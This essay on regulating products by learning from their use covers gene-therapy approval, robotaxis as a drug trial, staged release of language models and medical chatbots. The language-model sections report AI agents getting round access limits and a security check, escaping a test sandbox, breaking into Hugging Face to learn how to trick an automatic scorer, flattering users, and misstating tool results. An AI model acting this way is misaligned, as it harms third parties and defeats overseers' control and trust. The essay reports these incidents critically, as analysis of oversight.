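In the model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The firm first pays for research, and the public results raise or lower the estimated chance that the product is good. If that chance falls below a lower limit, the firm gives up, and if it reaches an upper limit, the product goes on sale. Public use then supplies more evidence, and the product comes off the market if the chance falls to a withdrawal limit. The firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would do no research, start selling at once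 and never withdraw the product.

Making the firm pay for all the harm would be a perfect remedy if the firm also received all the benefit, but it usually receives only part of it. Suppose a good drug is worth 10 a month to society, of which the maker earns 4, and a bad one costs society 6 a month, which the maker has to pay. Ignoring the value of learning more about the drug, society gains on average from its sale if the chance that it is good is above 37.5%, but the maker gains only if that chance is above 60%. Between those two figures, the maker keeps a worthwhile drug off the market. Reducing the penalty to 2.4 would lower the maker's break-even point to 37.5%, but its expected profit would be only 40% of society's gain, so it would do too little research.

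The best combination of approval rules and liability therefore depends on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the firm. When little of it does, the regulator should set the limits for approval and withdrawal where society would if it ran the research itself, and use liability to discourage firms from pursuing doubtful products. When much of it does, the regulator should drop liability and set both limits more leniently than society would, so that firms think the research worth doing. Henry and colleagues judge that other people get little of the benefit from most consumer products, much of it from drugs, and a share in between from aircraft. They also use the model to defend the early approval of COVID-19 vaccines and legal immunity for their makers.

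Robotaxis probably belong nearer to aircraft than to vaccines. Passengers pay for most of what they get, but pedestrians and other drivers benefit from a safer car without paying. That would favour some approval beforehand, close monitoring, and liability for injuries. However, the model doesn't account for firms hiding bad results, as Cruise did, or for the cost of withdrawing a product, and both matter a great deal for cars. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study decisions that are costly to undo and whose harm appears only after they take effect. They find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to review them again.

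### Elevidys

The gene therapy Elevidys has tested almost every part of this system. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which boys lack the protein dystrophin. Most can't walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. A single $3.2 million infusion uses a virus to carry a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin into the muscles.

The FDA gave Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys of four and five who could still walk. It based the approval on a surrogate measure, the amount of a shortened form of the protein dystrophin in the boys' muscles. Some of the agency's own reviewers doubted that this predicted any benefit, but Peter Marks, the official in charge, overruled them. Results from the confirmatory trial of 125 boys came out that October. After a year, treated boys scored 0.65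 points better than those given a placebo on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time taken to stand up, looked better.

The trial failed under the rules as written. In June 2024 Marks overruled the reviewers again, and the FDA gave the therapy regular approval for all patients aged four or over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

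In March 2025 Sarepta, the maker of Elevidys, announced that a 16-year-old had died of liver failure after treatment, and in June it announced the death of a 15-year-old. Neither could walk, and Sarepta stopped supplying the therapy for such patients. In July the death of a 51-year-old man, also from liver failure, became public. He had been in a trial of another Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. On 28 July the agency let it resume shipments for boys who could walk, after concluding that the therapy had not caused the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil.

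That November the FDA removed the approval for patients who can't walk, added its most serious kind of warning about liver failure, and required another safety study. The therapy was still on sale in July 2026, when Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that its sales were falling and new competitors were emerging.

The partial return was defensible on the numbers. More than 800 people had received Elevidys by mid-2025, roughly 140 of whom could not walk. Two of those 140 died, or 1 in 70. With no deaths from liver failure among the other 660 or so, the rule of three would put their risk below about 1 in 220. Older boys are heavier and get a larger total dose of the virus, which may explain the difference. But a risk of 1 in 220 is still large for a therapy whose main trial had failed. In July 2025 the European Medicines Agency's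 expert committee reviewed the same trial and recommended refusing approval.

Once the deaths were known, the FDA quickly used its power to withdraw the treatment, and it could limit the withdrawal to the group in most danger. It had been much less willing to act on a lack of benefit. Withdrawal also didn't help the patients who had already been treated. Nobody can remove the gene, and the infusion leaves antibodies that will probably prevent a boy from having a better therapy of the same kind later, a chance he would have kept by waiting.

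### Driverless cars as a drug trial

In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that Waymo's record resembled a trial that doctors stop early for overwhelming benefit, because it would be wrong to keep giving anyone the placebo. *AI vs. Human Drivers* sets this beside the opposite claim, from a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. The co-author wrote that if a drug trial had led to as many deaths as automated cars have, someone would surely have halted it, and that a drug company can't excuse such deaths by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

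The Green Book is wrong on that last point about how trials work, as several readers of the post objected. People die in most large cancer trials. A board stops a trial when too many more people die in the treated group than in the control group, which shows how many would have died anyway. The 56 deaths among treated patients in the heart trial were a reason to stop it only because the placebo group had far fewer, 22.

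We can test Slotkin's claim against a stopping boundary, the size of difference at which a trial can end early. If we treat Waymo and human drivers as two equal groups in a trial, Waymo's 3 serious crashes and the 58 expected of human drivers are seven standard errors apart. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is 4.56 standard errors at the first of five analyses, when it is strictest. There have been only three fatal crashes so far, so the evidence on deaths is far from reaching a boundary.

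CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* accepts Slotkin's view that the cars only need to be better than people, but denies that the trial is over. It compares early enthusiasm for Waymo with the Gates Foundation's support for small schools. The foundation had noticed that many of the best schools were small, but small schools are also common among the worst, because results from fewer students vary more. Some suspicion of this kind is reasonable for Waymo's record, since people cite it partly because it is the best of several companies' records, but luck can't plausibly explain a gap of seven standard errors. The warning applies better to deaths, and to places with snow or very different traffic.

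Serious injuries are a surrogate endpoint for deaths, and a much better one than irregular heartbeats were, because fatal crashes are usually more severe versions of the crashes that injure people. Still, a regulator who licenses a large fleet based on injury figures is giving something like accelerated approval, and should ask for confirming evidence on deaths by a fixed date.

Waymo's comparison also lacks random assignment. The company chooses where its cars drive, and nobody knows how many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. A city could settle this by allowing robotaxis in a randomly chosen half of its districts and counting every injury in both halves. If robotaxis did 5% of the driving in their districts and had 80% fewer injury crashes, the total there would fall by 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the city would have to record nearly 10,000 injury crashes in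 each half, which could take a long time, and more if the districts differed much.

The Green Book makes a stronger argument about who decides. In a drug trial, the researchers name the main outcome and the stopping rule before they begin, and an independent board applies them. Waymo decides what to publish and when, and no board has the authority to stop its cars at a limit set in advance. Trials also treat a death that the drug clearly caused differently from one that it failed to prevent. When teenagers given Elevidys died of liver failure, the FDA acted without waiting for the deaths to cross a statistical boundary, because Duchenne does not kill teenagers that way. Regulators should respond the same way when a driverless car drags a pedestrian, even if its fleet has fewer crashes than human drivers do.

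Consent is the hardest part of the comparison, because patients in a trial agree to take part and pedestrians don't. But since 1996, American rules have allowed research on unconscious emergency patients without their consent if their condition is life-threatening, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients themselves stand to benefit. The researchers must consult the community beforehand, publish their plans and results, and appoint an independent monitoring board. In a trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the mid-2000s, residents who objected could wear a bracelet saying so.

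Waymo's current service could meet the benefit condition, at least for injuries, but not the independent monitoring condition. A car known to be worse than human drivers would meet neither. Nobody has designed a way for people to opt out of having robotaxis on their street.

Cars are easier to withdraw than drugs. A company can park its whole fleet within hours, whereas a gene therapy stays with the patient for life. That is a good reason to license cars on less evidence than a gene therapy, provided that somebody will use the power to withdraw them. The FDA's experience with Makena suggests that withdrawal should not depend on a regulator's willingness to fight a company. Europe's conditional drug approvals lapse after a year unless the authorities renew them, so a maker that is late with its evidence has to ask for more time. A robotaxi permit could work the same way, lapsing if the operator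 did not publish its mileage.

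## Releasing language models in order to learn from their use

Developers don't have to run anything like a drug trial before releasing a language model. OpenAI favours iterative deployment, in which it uses what it learns from each release to correct the next. It has defended this practice for years, but its reasons have changed, as has its view of who should use a new model first.

### OpenAI's argument from 2019 to 2026

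In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. The company feared malicious use, so it published a small version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not recall one after publishing it, but it could have held back the next if people had misused the last. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

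OpenAI kept more control over GPT-3 by running it on its own servers. It began giving developers and researchers access in June 2020 and kept a waiting list for more than a year. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), its staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but they caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. They had also limited the length of the model's answers, because propagandists had previously written long articles by hand, but a pilot with a small number of customers showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

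This is good evidence that developers guess wrong about misuse. But OpenAI learned much of it while it was still restricting access, and the number of people it caught is not enough to tell how many it missed.

By March 2025 OpenAI had made the argument more general. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AI leaps suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, and developers can prepare only by treating weak models with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. In the second, models improve gradually, and developers can make each one safe by learning from the one before, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI added that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

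Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan GPT-2's release, objected that the company was rewriting its own history. Brundage said that the staged release was an early case of iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage also thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

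The dates support Brundage's account of the history. OpenAI published four versions over nine months and could have stopped after any of them, which is close to what it now recommends. The full model did no great harm, but that doesn't make the caution a mistake, just as a safe first dose in a drug trial doesn't mean that volunteers should have started on the full one. The complaint about the burden of proof is more debatable, because OpenAI also wrote that developers should act before a risk has fully appeared, and that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones.

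OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers three stages: research in a contained environment, closely monitored use inside the company, and finally release outside it with protections against misuse and misbehaviour. In September, the company had gone further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, where it said that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. OpenAI still believes in learning from use, but it now wants to start that learning inside the company.

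### What the argument needs

Iterative deployment reduces harm only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the model. The developer must also be able to correct the fault and limit the damage while working out how, and the lesson must apply to the next model.

Any of these can fail without the others. A user who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot may be fined a year later and never connect the fine to the advice. Developers can't correct a model that people have already downloaded, so the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks they can responsibly be much bolder with models they keep under their own control. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whom Nolan interviewed, doubted that lessons would always carry over from one model to the next. He said iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little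 each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's models would change so little between releases.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An update in April 2025 caused GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans.

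OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Results were good in its standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their ratings and how much they used it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery, which no test before release measured. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease. Seven weeks earlier, Brundage had warned about a burden of proof that would favour release.

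The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The fault was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so some people used the flattering version for up to five days.

OpenAI noticed the flattery quickly because it was conspicuous and users complained. The company could easily trace it to the update because it had started at the same time. Finding the cause within the training was harder. OpenAI believed several changes had combined to produce the flattery, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

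The flattery's effects on people are much harder to measure. If 2.5 million of the 500 million users (0.5%) would quit their jobs in an ordinary week, a flattering chatbot that made quitting 1% more likely would cause another 25,000 to quit. Nobody would notice the increase without a comparison group. The A/B test had provided one, but OpenAI used it mainly to learn whether people liked the model. Because people like flattery, a larger test of the same kind would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

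OpenAI did worst at limiting the harm, because it went from a small test to every user in two days. If it had kept the release to 1% of users, or five million people, over the weekend, their complaints would probably still have revealed the fault, and the other 495 million would have been spared it. The company later said it would sometimes add a phase in which volunteers could try a model early and comment on it.

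OpenAI also promised to test for flattery and to treat personality flaws as reasons to block a release. By March 2026 it was measuring how often its models encouraged emotional dependence or reinforced delusions, two related flaws that matter most for users in distress. OpenAI therefore applied the lesson to later models, at least by measuring these flaws.

### A model that its makers paused

In 2026 OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case it was told to share its results only inside the company, but it got past the limits on its internet access and posted them publicly. In another it evaded a security check. The company's tests, which suited shorter tasks, had not revealed this behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety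 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. Then it restored access for a limited group.

This is a better example of learning from use than the GPT-4o update, because few people had the model, and OpenAI was monitoring them and could switch it off. The evidence that the repair worked is more limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. But it had designed the safeguards with such failures in mind, so the replay couldn't show how they would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after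 it restored access, which is more convincing but covers a short period.

Even this limited use affected outsiders. The results the model posted were for a public contest in training a small language model. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cited it. The entry did no harm and may have helped them. But if the model had posted something dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken that back either.

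### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the paused model on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that its own agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents found an unknown software flaw and got out. They also entered four accounts on other services. According to an analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (summarised in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI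 attack on Hugging Face*).

Only OpenAI's researchers were using the models, so none of this was deployment. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the test, even though the test harmed a company that had no part in it.

The break-in also went badly by most of the five conditions. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July. Its first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but by the dates in its later report, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI conceded that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

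OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive, that they wanted the answers to the test, was also wrong or at least incomplete. METR and Redwood read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and concluded that the agents could already produce answers. They had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. A developer who relied on the first explanation might have hidden the answers more carefully and left the main incentive in place.

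OpenAI had already developed better monitoring in response to the long-running model, but it deliberately left those safeguards off during the hacking test. A company can therefore fail to apply what it learned from one model to another test in the same summer. After the break-in, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

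Keeping a model in the laboratory for more tests has risks too, and supporters of early release could cite them. But releasing these models to the public with their safeguards off would have been far worse. The risks are a better argument for giving dangerous tests their own safety threshold than for early release. That threshold would cover how well the developer has contained the models and whether anyone is watching them.

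### How many people the learning needs

A developer needs about 3N conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in N, by the rule of three. The table applies this to a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, assuming each has five conversations a week. The last column gives the harm done in that week by a more common fault, one that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

| Share of users with the new model | Conversations in a week | Rarest fault likely to occur at least once | Cases of a 1 in 10,000 fault |
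|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 million | 1 in 830,000 | 250 |
| 1% | 25 million | 1 in 8.3 million | 2,500 |
| Everyone | 2.5 billion | 1 in 830 million | 250,000 |

Releasing the model to even the smallest group would have been enough to reveal a fault as common as GPT-4o's flattery. The only additional faults that a release to everyone reveals are those rarer than one in several million, and only if somebody recognises the single bad conversation among millions of ordinary ones. It also multiplies the harm from every fault that a smaller release would have revealed. A developer who started with 0.1% of users and waited a week before each tenfold increase would reach everyone in three weeks.

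The small group has to resemble the public, or at least include the people most likely to have trouble. Volunteers who enjoy new technology may be harder to mislead than the average user. Some effects also appear only when nearly everyone has the model, such as changes to homework when a whole class can use a chatbot. OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt also depends on wide release, since schools can't easily adapt to something that one pupil in a hundred has. These are good reasons to release a model widely once its known faults are small, but not to use the whole public to find its faults.

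### Predicting faults from old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI finds some of a new model's faults before releasing it. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. A third model checks the new replies for faults, and the share of faulty replies serves as a forecast of how common those faults will be after release. Once the model is released, the researchers measure the same faults in real conversations to check the forecast.

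They tried this on 20 types of fault and about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, released between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual method, which tests a model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those tests covered nine kinds of prohibited content. In 13 cases, the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one version and the next. Replaying conversations predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the usual tests in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with little change, replaying conversations was right in 20 and the usual tests in 16.

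The method was less good at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They were more useful for the faults whose rates changed most, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

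Williams and colleagues give the rates for each fault. These four include one of the best forecasts and the worst.

| Fault (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of its tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 2 | 35 |

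The first row is impressive because the method predicted that the fault would triple. In the third row, it predicted a small fall in a fault that more than doubled, one that OpenAI had reason to watch after the GPT-4o update. The forecast for the calculator fault was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers found that most of their largest errors occurred because the simulation did not reproduce the real system closely enough. They estimated that a perfect reproduction would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering may fix much of the problem.

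The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after OpenAI had released the model, but before looking at the results. Their original forecasts, made before the release, were not significantly better than those from the usual tests.

Replaying conversations also helps because models can often recognise an artificial test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of both real and replayed conversations. The method can also find faults nobody thought to look for. It would have found the calculator fault before the release of GPT-5.1, where the fault first appeared. But this is only one case, which the researchers worked out afterwards, and they knew of no other important new fault in the period.

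Replaying old conversations with a new model can't replace a small release. By OpenAI's estimate, replay can't measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, but at 2.5 billion messages a week, such a fault could still occur up to 12,500 times a week. Replay tests only one reply at a time, so it can't show whether a person becomes dependent on a chatbot over a month. Old conversations also don't include the things people will try only once a stronger model makes them possible. A small release can reveal all of these, but it exposes some users to the risk of harm.

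It makes sense to test a new model first by replaying past conversations, which harms no users, then with a small group who have agreed to take part, and then with gradually larger shares of the public. Replay probably would have caught GPT-4o's flattery if somebody had told the checking model that flattery was a fault. Replay also lends some support to OpenAI's 2025 argument, since the conversations exist only because of earlier releases. But it weakens the case for exposing everyone to a new model to find its common faults.

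### What a drug trial would add

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, also quoted by Nolan, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. Medical researchers do experiment on people, but under rules that OpenAI has followed only in part.

Like a trial, the GPT-4o update had a way to measure success, but it mostly measured whether users liked the model, and nobody had written down which harms to look for. OpenAI's researchers did much better in the replay study, where they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported that the main one had failed. They could do the same for each release.

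OpenAI can also form a comparison group more easily than most drug companies can, because it can give two versions of a model to randomly chosen users on the same day. To learn about harm, it would have to follow both groups for longer and ask about their lives as well as their satisfaction with the product. Such a study needs the users' agreement. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update beforehand, because it expected the change to be subtle, and Hugging Face had not given consent either. The replay study came closer to consent because it used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, but agreeing to share old conversations is different from agreeing to try a new model.

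The largest gap is the lack of an outside body that can stop the experiment. After the break-in, METR and Redwood saw internal records that outsiders rarely see. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. That should make faults harder to miss. To do the work of a trial's monitoring board, the assessors would also need a rule, written before the release, for when to call a halt, and the company or a regulator would have to be bound to act when they called one.

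Outsiders can do some of the checking without private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with a public collection of older chatbot conversations. The average error rose from a factor of about 1.8 to 2.4, but the forecasts were still right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent body with early access to a model could therefore make its own rough forecast and compare it with the developer's.

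A full medical trial would be excessive for every change to a chatbot. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and a trial lasting several years would outlast the model. But developers can quickly write down what result would make them reverse a release. thezvi supports iterative deployment at present, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have committed to delaying it if several expert testers independently said that something was wrong. It would then have had to investigate their concerns before the fault reached 500 million people.

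## Chatbots used for medical advice and emotional support

OpenAI never had to show that ChatGPT was fit to act as a doctor or a therapist, because it released a general chatbot and people began using it as both. The standard "no worse than humans" is hard to apply to these uses because users differ in what they would do without the chatbot. A woman with a strange headache at two in the morning might otherwise call a doctor, search the web, ask her sister or go back to bed. The same chatbot answer could be worse than a doctor's advice but much better than no advice.

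Often the alternative to a chatbot is no help. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Even a mediocre chatbot might help many of them. But people who already have a therapist can use it too, and some may stop seeing the therapist. The chatbot adds much more risk for them than for people who had no other help.

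The benefits and harms of chatbots also differ in kind. With cars, both are crashes, either prevented or caused, so one can be subtracted from the other. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 lonely people a little less miserable and leads one young person to a death that would not otherwise have happened. A health economist might count the relief as a hundredth of a healthy year per person, or 100 years in total, which is more than the young person lost. But the person who died got none of that relief, and Scanlon would not let small gains to many people add up to outweigh a death.

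### A therapy chatbot against a waiting list

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Jacobson's group. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, about half of whom were randomly assigned to use Therabot while the rest were put on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns about eating by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

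Those percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, but people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points on the waiting list. The chatbot therefore accounts for about 3.7 points of the fall, which is less than half but still a large effect for a depression treatment. A waiting list is a fair baseline for people who can't find a therapist, but it doesn't show how Therabot compares with a therapist.

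Staff also supervised the conversations and stepped in 15 times over concerns about a user's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. The researchers warn that generative chatbots can be dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician is watching. The trial was too small to measure rare harm. Even if none of about 105 users had come to serious harm, the rule of three would only show that the risk was below about 1 in 35. ChatGPT has neither Therabot's specialised training nor its supervisors, so the trial's result is weak evidence for using ChatGPT as a therapist.

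### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinician types, but the clinician makes every decision. A green light means no concern, a yellow light comes with optional advice, and a red light opens a warning that the clinician has to read before continuing.

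*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Half of the clinicians in each clinic, chosen at random, had an AI decision-support tool. For the others, the tool ran without showing its warnings. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (one fewer per 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (one fewer per 14 visits). These figures imply that without the tool, about 35% of visits involved a diagnostic error and about 55% a treatment error, rates high enough that even a flawed assistant can do a lot of good.

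It is less clear whether patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, Penda would need about 24,000 answered calls in each group to detect it reliably, and it had fewer than 8,000. The doctors rated written notes, so some of the gain may come from better note-taking. OpenAI paid for the study, helped write it and chose the doctors, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat it.

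Penda learned from using the tool that, during the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left nearly as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't, so it began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. It also found that the tool became too slow when many clinicians used it at once, which earlier testing had missed. There are few safer ways for a company to learn from public use, because the tool's mistakes could reach a patient only through a trained person. Penda's safety reports contained no case of harm caused by the tool's advice.

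### What happens when patients ask for themselves

Members of the public who consult a chatbot have no clinician to catch its mistakes or their own. To test how people manage without that check, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and how urgently the patient should seek care. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. *Nature Medicine* published the experiment in 2026.

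On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using them named one in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%, no better than the control group on either measure. Participants often left out important symptoms, or didn't pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot offered several. The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But a developer can't establish that by testing the model by itself on exam questions, because most of the failures arose in the interaction between the model and the person.

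OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its advice on how urgently patients needed care, using 60 cases written by clinicians. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's sex, and collected 960 answers. Three doctors had independently judged how urgent each case was, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

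The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it advised less urgent care than the doctors in 52% of emergency cases, including some of impending respiratory failure. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when somebody played down the symptoms. An increase of that size would raise a 10% chance of such advice to about 57%. Messages directing suicidal users to a crisis service also appeared inconsistently.

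Whether a 52% failure rate harms people depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 100 people with a real emergency ask it and all follow its advice, so that 48 go to hospital at once. If 70 would have gone without asking, the chatbot has kept 22 people away. If only 30 would have gone, it has sent 18 more. People who feel sure they need an ambulance presumably call one, so those who ask may be the ones inclined to wait. The study had no group of patients deciding for themselves, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

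Even so, the chatbot's errors look avoidable. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a tool for doctors, which leaned towards more urgent care. Too much caution is also a problem. If one in 100 people who ask has an emergency, a tool that wrongly sends a fifth of the others to hospital sends about 20 people unnecessarily for each person who needs to go.

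### The lawsuits

In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33 cases. One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised death (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

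The families rely partly on product liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective design without proof that it was careless. OpenAI argues that those rules don't apply because ChatGPT is a service. That question was still open in early December. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

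States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June, and eight more followed on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Some private suits concern medical advice. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

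Lawsuits over individual suicides can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the total number, though a court can examine what it wrote to a particular person and may conclude that OpenAI should have prevented it. About 9 per 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. A chatbot that prevented more deaths than it caused would still leave some bereaved families with terrible transcripts, while the families of people it saved would have no reason to sue and might never know it had helped.

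### 1.2 million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that this was about 1.2 million people, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

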